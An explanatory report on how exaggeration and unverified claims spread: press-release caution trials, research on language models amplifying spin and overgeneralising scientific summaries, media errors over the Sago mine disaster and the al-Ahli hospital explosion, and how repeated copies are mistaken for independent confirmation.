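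The two analyses differ so much because the suggestions changed few of the releases. Of the 144 releases in the two groups with alignment, 55 already matched the evidence, 30 made no causal claim, press offices rejected the suggestions for 24, and only 35 changed. Many releases in the other groups were also cautious already. Among the finished releases about observational studies, 76 percent of headlines were cautious where the researchers had tried to align them, compared with 70 percent where they had not.

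A six-point gap between the releases could not have produced a large gap in the news. If an aligned headline on a release raises the chance of an aligned news headline by 28 points, as the as-treated figures suggest, a six-point gap between releases should produce a gap of about two points in the news. The trial found a gap of four points. This small result is compatible with a large effect of wording, but it is weak evidence for one. The results by group also give reason for doubt, because news headlines matched the evidence more often than in the control group (52 percent) only when both changes were made (62 percent). The rate was 49 percent with alignment alone and 52 percent with the added sentence alone. The trial was too small to explain why the two changes should work only together.

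The control releases may have been so careful because press officers who volunteer for a trial of cautious wording already favor it, or because they take more care when they know someone will look. Caveats about cause and effect had appeared in fewer than 10 percent of these offices' releases on observational studies in 2014 and 2015, but they were in more than 30 percent of the drafts the researchers received.

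Caveats rarely reached readers, even when press releases included them. When a release had a caveat about cause and effect, 20 percent of the resulting stories included one, compared with under 1 percent when the release had none. In the intention-to-treat analysis, the figures were 15 and 10 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Many press officers assume that caution reduces coverage. In the intention-to-treat analysis, 55 percent of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had tried to align them. That result is weak evidence if the suggestions barely changed the releases, because they could then barely have changed the coverage. The as-treated analysis is more useful here. Aligned and unaligned releases got coverage at rates within two points of each other, and 66 percent of releases with a statement about cause and effect got coverage, compared with 52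 percent of those without. This last difference may arise because press officers add caveats when they already expect a lot of interest.

The observational studies hint that exaggeration may slightly increase news coverage. In both 2011 and 2014–15, exaggerated releases got more coverage for each of the three kinds of exaggeration, by 1 to 12 points. None of these six differences was statistically significant, but all were in the same direction. A Dutch study of 129 university releases, which Bratton and colleagues describe, found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Any advantage seems too small to justify misleading people.

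### Language models and spin in trial abstracts

In medical research, "spin" means presenting a study's results in a way that misleads readers, deliberately or not, about how well a treatment works. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes three main forms. Scientists may report results selectively, for example by dropping a disappointing outcome, draw conclusions that the results do not support, or extend the results to patients they never studied. Audits in various medical fields have found spin in 47 to 71 percent of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

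Abstracts are often the only part of a paper that is free to read, so doctors rely on them, as does any AI system that cannot get past a paywall. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether spin in an abstract affects language models as it affects people. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that made the treatment sound good although the main results were not statistically significant. For an experiment published in 2014, other researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin, kept it to about the same length and hidden the names of the drugs.

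One of the original abstracts was for a study that compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer in 400 patients. The cancer took slightly longer to progress with treatment A, but the difference could well have been due to chance. The scientists concluded that A was "at least as effective" as the alternative, with some results slightly in its favor. The conclusion in the rewritten abstract was that A was "not more effective".

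Yun and colleagues gave both versions of every abstract to 22 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several versions of Llama. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, their ratings were 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin. Clinicians and cancer researchers answered the same question in the 2014 experiment, and their ratings were 0.71 points higher with spin. All 22 models showed a larger difference than the human experts.

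When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67 percent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97 percent of the time. But when the question was about the treatment, spin swayed even the models that were good at detecting it.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the two versions of an abstract do not always contain the same information. The breast cancer abstract without spin also reports the death rates in both groups and another result that showed no significant difference. A careful reader should rate the treatment somewhat lower with that information, so the ideal gap between the two ratings is probably not zero. That does not explain why the models' gap was almost five times that of the experts, who read the same pairs.

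Instructions narrowed the gap considerably. The average fell from 3.38 to 1.94 when the researchers told the models whether each abstract contained spin. It fell to 1.14, not far above the human figure, when they asked a model to check for spin and then rate the treatment in the same answer. For example, GPT-4o Mini had rated a screening method 7 with spin and 3 without, but gave it 4 and 2 after checking for spin first.

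The researchers also had all the models rewrite the abstracts at an American fifth-grade reading level (about age ten). Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher, depending on the model doing the rating, when the original abstract had spin, so the spin had survived the rewriting. The study doesn't show how strongly the spin would affect people, because no people read the summaries and the three models that rated them are themselves swayed by spin. Yun and colleagues say it is unclear whether the summaries made the spin worse.

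The average gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, in a further test with 150 abstracts from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. This time GPT-4o had removed the spin, and it may have removed less than the human editors did. Checking for spin first also helped less than it had with the cancer trials.

This experiment is about inherited exaggeration, since the scientists had put the spin into the abstracts themselves. The experts' smaller gap suggests that trained readers discount some of what they read. A model that has only the abstract can do some of this too, at least when told to.

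### Summaries broader than their source

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines what models add to their sources by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Those texts were 200 abstracts from leading medical and scientific journals and 100 full medical articles. The study does not assess whether the scientists' conclusions were justified, so a model that copied an exaggerated conclusion exactly would count as accurate.

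They looked for three ways in which a summary can become broader than its source. It can turn a result about particular patients into a claim about a whole category of people. It can change the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one trial becomes what happens in general. It can also turn a description into a recommendation. In one abstract, the scientists reported that two specified doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, and omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the finding about body mass index.

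Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already had a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 89 of Llama 3.3's and 19 of Claude 2's. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Among other companies' models, the newer ones were mostly worse than the older ones, with ChatGPT-4.5 as an exception.

When the researchers told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the increase in broad conclusions over the original abstracts rose from 45 to 60 percentage points for ChatGPT-4o and from 26 to 67 for DeepSeek. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 11 to 4. Nobody knows why, though Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might prompt it, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, worked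 better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot through its website cannot change this setting.

Some of the changes they counted are slight. One of their examples is a summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" in the scientists' statement linking bariatric surgery to less cancer, and few readers would feel misled by that. For the four older models, the number of summaries that became too broad equals the number that changed from past to present tense, so every overly broad summary seems to have included a change of tense. That makes a rate of 70 percent less alarming than it first appears, although the dulaglutide summary shows that a summary can lose more than the past tense.

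Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some models with the medical experts who summarize new research for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but those from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were, by a wide margin. However, specialists who write for other doctors are among the most careful science writers, so the comparison does not establish that a model exaggerates more than a university press officer or a tired reporter. The studies of British press releases do not establish this either, because they defined exaggeration differently.

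### Tests of newer models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) tested five models on 397 sentences containing scientific findings. The models were asked either to paraphrase each sentence or to rewrite it as if for The New York Times, and another model judged whether the result expressed more or less certainty than the original. Paraphrasing changed the level of certainty in 48 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60 percent for a small Gemini 3.1 model. In newspaper style, both reached about 75 percent, because they dropped hedges and used phrases common in science reporting, such as "scientists have discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' own verbs and changed the level of certainty in 44 percent of cases.

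Those figures include sentences that became less certain, but most of the models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. When 129 people judged which sentence sounded more certain in a sample of the pairs, their agreement was poor, although the judging model matched their average opinion better than a typical individual did. So some of the changes must be small enough for many readers to miss.

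Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in medical text. The researchers had models paraphrase sentences from X-ray reports, then repeatedly paraphrase the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty in 20 percent of cases after one round and in 40 percent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. If several outlets use models to reword one another's copy, a "possibly" in a medical report might soon disappear. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. All five models were small or fairly old, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

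Other recent results are more favorable to the models. For *SciZoom* (2026), two specialists checked 223 statements that a language model had written about the contributions of 50 machine-learning papers. The papers fully supported 91.7 percent of the statements, and none was unsupported. This is consistent with the results on certainty, because a specialist who asks whether a paper supports a statement could well accept one that omits the paper's "may". *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a test with journalists' documents, where the models seldom invented facts but added interpretations that the documents did not support.

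Models may write the broad summaries partly because they rate broad statements as more convincing than people do. In the survey for *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated unqualified scientific statements higher than both laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science, while the human respondents disliked them.

A model can also overstate a finding because it has read only the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an OpenAI model read thousands of full papers from eight journals and rate how strongly the researchers stated their main result in each section. In six of the journals, including one on healthcare, the claims were weakest in the discussion section, where researchers usually explain their study's limitations. The exceptions were the humanities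 and social science journals. A single model produced these ratings and no person checked them, but they suggest that an AI system is more likely to get the strength of a claim right if it has access to the whole paper.

The Cardiff group compared reporters' finished stories with both the press release and the paper, but none of these researchers did the same for models. Yun and colleagues varied the spin in the source, so they could detect how much of it a model passes on, while Peters and Chin-Yee, like Belem and colleagues, took the source as correct and could detect only what the model adds. An experimenter could give a model an exaggerated release, with and without the paper, and compare each resulting story with the paper. This would show how much exaggeration the model repeats from the release, how much it adds, and whether it uses the paper to correct the release.

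### How the chatbot study became news

Peters and Chin-Yee's own findings changed when they were reported secondhand. Utrecht University, where Peters works, announced them in *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. According to the announcement, models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases. In the paper, that figure refers to conclusions broader than the source, and the researchers had not assessed whether those conclusions were wrong. It was also the worst result, from Llama 3.3 when instructed to avoid inaccuracies.

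Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* opened with the claim that language models are becoming less "intelligent" with each new version. The researchers had not measured intelligence, and the Claude models had stayed close to their sources throughout. The article also reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts covered only 600 of those summaries and did not include Llama.

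An editor with the paper at hand could have corrected all of that. The "five times" is harder to catch because Live Science copied it correctly from the abstract, where Peters and Chin-Yee wrote that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations. Their figure is an odds ratio of 4.85. If a fifth of the experts' summaries had been too broad, that ratio would put the models at 55 percent, which is less than three times as many.

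## Two disasters reported without direct access: Sago in 2006 and al-Ahli in 2023

On the morning of January 2, 2006, an explosion in the Sago coal mine in West Virginia trapped thirteen men. Around midnight on the night of January 3, news organizations across the United States reported that twelve of them were alive, when only one was. An editor who doubts a story about a health study can read the paper, but no editor could look into the mine that night to check the report.

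The rescuers' testimony shows much of what went wrong. McAteer, Bethell and colleagues (2006) assembled it in *The Sago Mine Disaster*, a report for the state's governor.

### How one survivor became twelve

Rescuers had already found one body when a team reached the far end of the mine at about 11:40 p.m. The team had permission to hurry ahead of its usual communications in the hope of finding someone alive. The air there contained so much carbon monoxide that the men had to speak through face masks, and their handheld radios worked only over about 500 feet in a straight line. A message to the surface had to pass from the team to a man with a radio in a nearby tunnel, then to rescuers at the end of a cable, then along the cable to a base in breathable air, and then by mine phone to the command center.

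Jim Klug, the team's captain, and Bill Tucker, a state mine inspector, heard a gasp and found twelve men behind a curtain they had hung to keep out the smoke. Tucker turned back to yell for help and, by his own account, shouted, "They're over here and they're alive!" Nobody had checked the men yet, and within moments the rescuers realized that all but one had died. When a rescuer moved one of the bodies, air left in its lungs came out as a moan, and word of a second survivor went back before the team could cancel it. The man with the radio remembered hearing that the team had found all the men and needed medical help. The message that reached the base was that twelve men were alive.

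Chris Lilly, who was at the base, remembered asking for confirmation and getting it, but another rescuer there remembered that nobody had confirmed anything before the call to the surface. Confirmation would have been worth little, because Lilly could ask only the man at the other end of the cable, who had not seen the miners either.

The team soon sent a correction along the same route. The man with the radio called out that only one person was alive, but he didn't wait for an answer, because he saw the lights of the men carrying the survivor and ran to help them.

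At 11:45 p.m. the words "12 alive" came over a loudspeaker in the command center, and people there began celebrating. Ty Coleman, who was in charge there for the mine's owner, International Coal Group, testified that he had said they needed to confirm it. McAteer and colleagues found no evidence that anyone tried. Access to the center was loosely controlled, and people soon passed the news by cell phone to the families waiting in Sago Baptist Church, where somebody rang the bells. The story also gained a detail that could not have come from the rescuers. Several relatives remembered a company official telling them that the miners would come to the church before going for medical treatment.

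A precaution against leaks then made the rescuers' report harder to understand. Some people in the command center feared that reporters were listening in, so the rescuers had been told to call a body an "item". At 12:18 a.m. Klug reported one man on a stretcher and 11 items. Tim Martin, a company safety director who had helped devise the code, understood at once, but his colleagues insisted that twelve people were coming out. Martin made them drop the code, and somebody asked the rescuers whether they had 11 survivors and one man on a stretcher. The answer was "No, it's the other way around", meaning that 11 men were dead and one was alive.

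The command center therefore had the correct news by 12:30, but the families celebrated for two more hours. Bennett Hatfield, the company's chief executive, testified that many people in the room still hoped the eleven might be comatose. The rescuers had no doubt that the men were dead. At about 1:45 company officials asked the state police to warn the clergy that the first reports might have been too optimistic, but the warning never reached the families. Hatfield went to the church only after a second team had examined the bodies and reported, at 2:35, that all eleven men were dead.

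Some retellings have simplified the error. Frank Langfitt, who covered Sago for NPR, writes in Nieman Reports that the rescuers' first message was correct (twelve men found, one alive) and that it changed as it passed through five relay stations. McAteer and colleagues describe four links and say the confusion started with the first shout. According to Michigan Public's *Sago Mine Rescuer Admits Giving False Hope* (2006), Tucker apologized to the families at a public hearing that spring. McAteer and colleagues thought nobody should blame him.

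### Reports that became more certain

Many newspapers relied on the Associated Press (AP). *Were the media at fault in coverage of miners story* (Noveck, 2006) gives the AP's own account of its dispatches, and Newswatch's *Media outlets struggled to offer accurate information in wake of disaster* (2006) reproduces several of them. The news reports were worded most confidently after the command center had learned the truth.

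| Time | At the mine | In the news |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45–11:52 p.m. | The command center hears that 12 are alive | CNN reports the news as unconfirmed, and AP attributes it to family members |
| About 12:05 a.m. | The families celebrate | CNN reports the rescue as fact |
| 12:18–12:30 a.m. | Rescuers explain that only one man is alive | AP moves the attribution down to the third paragraph, and a member of Congress tells CNN that 12 are alive |
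| 1:00 a.m. | The survivor leaves the mine | |
| 2:32–2:35 a.m. | A second team confirms 11 deaths | AP's story still opens with 12 survivors, as fact |
| 2:46 a.m. | The families have heard the truth | A woman leaving the church tells CNN |
| 2:57 a.m. | | AP sends out a correction |

AP went through five versions of the story between its first dispatch and the one at 12:25 without adding any new evidence about the miners' condition. It did add a quotation from the governor, Joe Manchin: "They told us they have 12 alive." Anderson Cooper at first told CNN viewers that the network could not independently confirm the news. He dropped that warning within 15 minutes, according to Michigan Public's *Sago* (2006).

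According to Newswatch's *Media forced to explain inaccurate reports on tragedy* (2006), the Newseum, a museum about the press, examined 250 American front pages the next morning and found that slightly more than half reported that the miners had survived. The inaccurate report ran in about 45 percent of USA Today's 2.2 million copies and in all 325,000 copies of the Star Tribune in Minneapolis. Most of the stories did not explain that the news came secondhand from relatives. Newswatch's *News outlets scrambled to rectify reports* (2006) quotes more careful headlines from The Baltimore Sun ("12 Coal Miners Alive in W.Va., Families Say") and The Boston Globe's first edition ("12 Miners Reportedly Found Alive").

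The Washington Post stated the rescue as fact, and other newspapers printed its story because they subscribed to its news service. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the Press Got the Sago Story Wrong* (2006) found no source for the rescue in the Post's article. It also dismissed as untrue the Post's statement that the miners had barricaded themselves in a pocket of breathable air and waited. That was partly unfair, because the men had hung their curtain as a barricade and waited behind it, though the air was not breathable.

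### Several sources and one phone call

Jonathan Klein, president of CNN's American network, defended its coverage by citing "two pretty good sources", Manchin and Representative Shelley Moore Capito. An ABC producer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Media Take Hard Look at What Went Wrong* that his program had waited until the news was "double, triple, quadruple sourced". That much sourcing would seem to satisfy the two-source rule easily.

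But the sources were not independent. Manchin told NBC that he had heard the news from the families at the church, and added, "We had no confirmation." AP reported that he had heard it from "rescue people", while Time described Hatfield hugging him as the command center celebrated. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but they all trace back to the same phone call from the mine. It is unclear who told Capito, but the call is the only known origin of the claim that twelve men had survived. When she spoke on CNN at 12:28, the command center was already hearing the opposite.

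John Stack of Fox News described how official or semi-official people repeated the same information "until it became perceived fact". Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, thought reporters should have questioned the sources of the good news, asking the governor "How do you know?" and the families "Who told you?" Good answers would have led back to the command center, where the company was not talking to the press. Cooper did ask Lynette Roby where she had got her information when she came out of the church at 2:46 a.m. and told him that only one man had lived.

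Reporters also had some evidence that did not depend on the phone call. Langfitt knew the company had found fatal levels of carbon monoxide in the mine that day. He had covered mine disasters in Kentucky and was almost certain the men were dead. Becky Wagoner of The Inter-Mountain, a small daily 30 miles away, stayed at the company's media center when many of her colleagues left for the church. Every official briefing had taken place there, but nobody came to announce a rescue. She also heard that 12 ambulances had gone in and only one was coming out.

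The Inter-Mountain was an afternoon newspaper, so it could wait for the official announcement before printing. Its editor, Linda Skidmore, also kept the report of a rescue off the website, according to Newswatch's *Local W.Va. Paper Says Skepticism Helped it Avoid Mining Story Goof* (2006). She knew that local people often repeated things they had heard on a police scanner or overheard, and the news about the miners had spread in much the same way. Morning papers had a harder choice, but the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette stopped its presses and waited, The Washington Times (2006) reported.

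### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

On October 17, 2023, ten days after Hamas attacked Israel and the war in Gaza began, an explosion killed many people at al-Ahli Arab hospital in Gaza City. The Hamas-run Gaza health ministry blamed an Israeli airstrike and said about 500 people had died. The Israeli military first said it was investigating, then later blamed a misfired rocket from Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that often works with Hamas. Hamas called the explosion a "horrific massacre" and held Israel responsible, according to *NYT admits error in Gaza hospital report*.

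The New York Times put the ministry's claim at the top of its website. Poynter (2023) gives the headline as "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry Says". Mediaite's *New York Times Says in Editors’ Note It ‘Relied Too Heavily’* gives the first version as "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say". Whichever came first, the accusation comes before the attribution in both.

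The editors then removed the accusation. One later headline, quoted by Lawfare, was "At Least 500 Dead in Blast at Gaza Hospital, Palestinians Say". In another, Israel and the Palestinians blamed each other for a blast "That Killed Hundreds". The second headline was fairer about who was responsible, but it stated as fact a death toll that had also come from the ministry.

The death toll remains uncertain. Gaza's health authorities also reported 471, according to JNS's report on the *NYT*, while American intelligence officials estimated between 100 and 300.

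In an editors' note on October 23, the Times acknowledged that the early versions of its coverage, and their prominence in a headline, a news alert and social media, had "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify those claims. The editors maintained that the top of the website had changed within two hours. Stoll (2023) disputed this in *New York Times Editors’ Note on Gaza Hospital Coverage Is as Phony* and accused them of whitewashing their carelessness.

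The ministry's statement was a primary source for what the ministry claimed, and the first headlines summarized it faithfully. But the Times had not established what caused the explosion, and readers could easily assume from a large headline at the top of its website that it had. Attributing the claim to "Palestinians" also obscured that it came from officials of a government at war with Israel.

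The BBC made a different mistake. Its correspondent Jon Donnison, speaking live from Jerusalem, said that the Israeli military was investigating, but that given the size of the explosion it was "hard to see what else this could be" other than one or more Israeli airstrikes (Michigan Public, 2023). This was his own inference rather than a claim he was passing on. He had not seen the site, so he could judge the explosion only from pictures and what others told him. If the reported death toll influenced him, he was relying on the same officials who blamed Israel.

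The Israeli government accused the BBC of a "modern blood libel". The BBC accepted that "it was wrong to speculate in this way" but pointed out that Donnison had never reported an Israeli strike as fact (*BBC News deputy CEO admits mistake in live coverage of Gaza hospital*, Jersey Evening Post, 2023). According to the longer version of the statement in Israel National News, the program had also repeatedly told viewers it had not yet verified who was behind the blast. Viewers therefore heard both the warning and a correspondent's guess, and they probably remembered the guess more easily.

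### What investigators concluded

Poynter reported that American, British and French military intelligence all judged that the missile had probably come from within Gaza. These governments supported Israel, and allied intelligence services share information, so their findings may not be independent.

Human Rights Watch, which has often accused Israel of unlawful attacks, reached a similar conclusion in November 2023 after studying photographs, videos and satellite images and interviewing witnesses. It found that the explosion apparently came from a rocket-propelled munition of a kind that Palestinian armed groups commonly use. It did not establish who fired the weapon and called for a full investigation. It could not corroborate the figure of 471 deaths, which it said seemed too high for the visible damage.

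In 2024, Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, argued that the video evidence did not support Israel's account that a Palestinian rocket had misfired. None of these investigators had the remains of the weapon, which could have provided much stronger evidence. Most published assessments favor a rocket from Gaza as the cause, but they do not prove it, and Hamas and Israel still blame different sides.

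Foreign news organizations had little direct access to the hospital, but Palestinian journalists were already in Gaza, and some worked for international agencies. Even Stoll's article attacking the Times appears with a photograph that Ahmed Zakot took at the hospital for Reuters the day after the explosion. Journalists at the site could photograph the damage and interview survivors, but the photographs and interviews would not necessarily show where the weapon had come from.

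After the October 7 attack, Israel stopped foreign reporters from entering Gaza independently. It took some in under military escort, which let the army decide where they went. The Foreign Press Association, which represents correspondents for international media in Israel and the Palestinian territories, challenged this in Israel's Supreme Court, but the ban was still in force at the end of 2025. For more than two years, most foreign outlets therefore depended on Palestinian colleagues for firsthand reporting from Gaza.

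### Publishing before the facts are clear

Martin Baron, then editor of The Boston Globe, defended its Sago coverage by saying, "At some point you have to publish." He argued that if he had waited for every last piece of information, the paper would have come out at noon. His sources had seemed credible, and the Globe had named them. Len Downie of The Washington Post attributed the error to the people in charge of the rescue, not to his newspaper.

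They had a point. The company had the correct information at 12:30 and let the false story spread while newspapers were printing. Governors are normally good sources on a rescue in their own state, and an editor who refused to publish anything from officials without separate evidence would miss a lot of urgent, accurate news. In Gaza, too, the public needed to know quickly that an explosion had killed many people at a hospital, even though nobody could yet establish who was responsible.

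But editors could have published early and told readers what they had been unable to verify, without delaying the paper much. Greg Mitchell, editor of the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, thought the Sago reports should have presented the news of survivors as possible but unconfirmed. A writer for Poynter (2006) suggested that newspapers use a box beside the story to tell readers that the situation was still changing and direct them to the website for updates.

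Marcia Myers, The Baltimore Sun's national editor, said that she and a copy editor had included "Families Say" in the Sago headline as a safety net. In 2023 the Times also put the claim first in its headline and ended with "Palestinians Say". Its editors later decided that they should have been "more explicit about what information could be verified", as quoted in The New York Sun's *New York Times*. The Times had more reason to be careful, because the health ministry belonged to one side in a war, whereas the miners' relatives had no interest in misleading anyone. But neither newspaper told readers in its headline that it had been unable to check the claim. The Times could have written a headline just as quickly that said the cause of the explosion was unknown.

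Extra time can also expose a source who seems to have direct access. While the families at Sago were celebrating, a woman in a nurse's uniform with an identity tag approached Sharyn Alfonsi of CBS. Unlike the governor, she claimed to have seen the rescued miners herself. She said she had been treating them and described their medical conditions in detail. According to Langfitt, she had made it all up. Alfonsi was preparing a report for the morning and never broadcast the woman's story.

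## When copies are counted as confirmation: a hoax quotation and a test of language models

The French composer Maurice Jarre died on March 28, 2009. When the news broke, Shane Fitzgerald, a 22-year-old student at University College Dublin, made up a quotation and added it to Jarre's Wikipedia page. He was researching globalization and wanted to show that journalists use the internet as a primary source, according to The Irish Times' *Student's Wikipedia hoax quote used worldwide in newspaper obituaries*. In the quotation, Jarre calls his life "one long soundtrack" and expects to hear a final waltz in his head when he dies. Fitzgerald thought that blogs and minor news sites might use it, according to *In the news* (2009) in Wikipedia's newsletter, The Signpost.

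Wikipedia's editors deleted the quotation twice on March 30 because it had no source, once after six minutes, but Fitzgerald's third attempt stayed up for about 25 hours. On March 31 The Guardian printed an obituary that opened with one part of the quotation and closed with another. The Independent, BBC Music Magazine's website and newspapers in India and Australya used it too. Nobody noticed the hoax for weeks, until Fitzgerald e-mailed the newspapers. The Guardian then published a correction, which Columbia Journalism Review's *The Wikiback Effect* (2009) reproduces. But dozens of blogs and newspaper sites still had the quotation when The Irish Times reported the hoax in May.

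WisBlawg's *Student's Wikipedia Hoax Fools Journalists, Bloggers* (2009) quotes Yahoo Tech's verdict that Wikipedia had passed the test and journalism had flunked. That is a little generous to Wikipedia, where the hoax quotation stood for a whole day, though its volunteers had at least asked where the words came from.

A reporter who searched for the quotation in April would have found it in several respected newspapers. This is an example of circular sourcing, in which a claim seems to have several sources but they all got it from the same place. In the purest form, the first source ends up citing one of its own copies. Wikipedia's editors had wanted a source for the quotation, and The Guardian's obituary would have looked like a good one. The obituary writer may have been fooled in a similar way, because by then various other websites had copied the words from Wikipedia. The officials and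 relatives at Sago had also seemed to confirm one another, but they were all relying on one phone call.

Columbia Journalism Review compared the hoax to a "barium meal", in which the British intelligence service MI5 looked for a leak by giving each suspect a slightly different version of some information and seeing which version got out. An invented quotation also reveals copying, since two journalists are unlikely to invent the same sentence about a waltz independently. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) applies this principle to databases, with an example in which ten sources list the capitals of five American states. Two sources that give the right capital may both have looked it up. But when two unreliable sources give the same wrong capital, that agreement is about 49 times as likely if one copied from the other as if they worked separately. Using this evidence requires knowing that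 the capital is wrong.

### What another report is worth

Suppose that 20 of every 100 claims of some kind are true, and that a newspaper reports 80 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones. The newspaper is then four times as likely to report a claim if it is true. It will report 16 true claims and 16 false ones, so a reader who sees one of these reports should think the claim has a 50 percent chance of being true.

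If two more newspapers, each as reliable as the first, investigate independently, all three will report about ten of the true claims and fewer than one of the false ones, so a claim with three independent reports is 94 percent likely to be true. In odds, the claim starts at 1 to 4 and each independent report multiplies the odds by four, so three reports bring them to 16 to 1.

But if the other two newspapers copy whatever the first one prints, readers will see all 32 claims three times, and half of those claims will still be false. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports will be 94 percent confident in each claim, when the probability that it is true is only 50 percent.

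The philosopher Alvin Goldman made the general argument in 2001, when he asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. To show why counting the experts on each side can mislead, he imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong, their agreement is no evidence that he is right, however many of them there are. A follower's agreement does add some evidence if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when he is wrong, so Goldman did not require complete independence.

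David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, also philosophers, replied that people who depend on someone else's word are rarely so uncritical. Coady pointed out that a follower who is good at choosing whom to believe gives us a reason to trust the person chosen. Lackey argued that people can rely on a source and still watch for signs that it is unreliable. People who do this would have rejected some of the source's falsehoods.

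Their reply fits the same arithmetic. Suppose that two other newspapers do no reporting of their own but screen what they copy, and that each passes on 60 percent of the true claims it receives and 40 percent of the false ones. Each is then 1.5 times as likely to pass on a true claim as a false one. If both print a claim that the first newspaper reported, the probability that it is true rises from 50 to 69 percent. The copies do add evidence, but less than one more independent report, which would have raised the probability to 80 percent.

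The two newspapers have to screen the claim separately. If the second prints everything the first has approved, the probability is only 60 percent. Readers also seldom learn when a newspaper rejects a claim. If one newspaper prints it and the other rejects it as doubtful, the probability should go back to 50 percent, but the reader sees only the original and a copy.

So Goldman's critics disagree with him more about how people behave than about the logic, and the answer will differ from one newsroom to another. A repeater's screening matters only if it can separate true claims from false ones. Fitzgerald had written his quotation carefully so that it would not distort Jarre's life, so an editor who rejected quotations that sounded out of character would have let it through as easily as a real one. Asking for a source was a better test, since a real quotation is more likely to have one.

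Most secondhand reports lie somewhere between a pure copy and an independent report. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exactly how much such reports are worth in a simple case. A source answers a yes-or-no question, possibly wrongly, and three reporters pass the answer on, each with some chance of getting it wrong. Each report on its own is right 65 percent of the time. If the reporters' errors are uncorrelated, three reports that agree are worth three independent ones. They are worth 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and a single report at 1. On the same logarithmic scale, the original report and the two screened copies in the newspaper example are worth about 1.6.

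The value drops quickly. Even at a correlation of 0.3, the third report adds less than a fifth of what an independent one would.

### Three reprints of a lie

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how often news articles are copies and then tested whether language models count copies as confirmation. The first part covered 200,000 English articles published between 2017 and 2019 by 6,877 outlets. A program compared overlapping five-word sequences in the first 2,000 characters of each article and linked 18.9 percent of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Most copy chains involved only two outlets, but 165 involved 11 or more.

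In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 27 were linked by mistake because they shared only standard text, such as a login page or a paywall notice. Of the rest, 52 were wire copy, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated material and 8 came from press releases. Removing the standard text from all the articles hardly changed the overall share. The true amount of copying must be higher than 18.9 percent, because the sample of articles held only about 28 percent of the full collection and many copies had no match in it. The program also missed stories that a journalist had rewritten, which the Cardiff researchers had included when they traced stories by hand.

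In the second part, four models acted as fact-checkers. Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small models that run on an ordinary computer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are larger models from Google. The researchers used false claims about 80 invented facts, for example that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The people did not exist, so the models could rely only on the reports. Each report was one sentence under the name of an invented newspaper, and the models had to answer "True" or "False".

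| Share of false claims accepted | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

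Without any report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. Adding two more reprints raised acceptance from 6 to 71 percent for Llama 3.2 and from 21 to 90 percent for phi4, although the reprints contained no new information. A note that read, in part, "they are one source, not 3" made no significant difference to either model.

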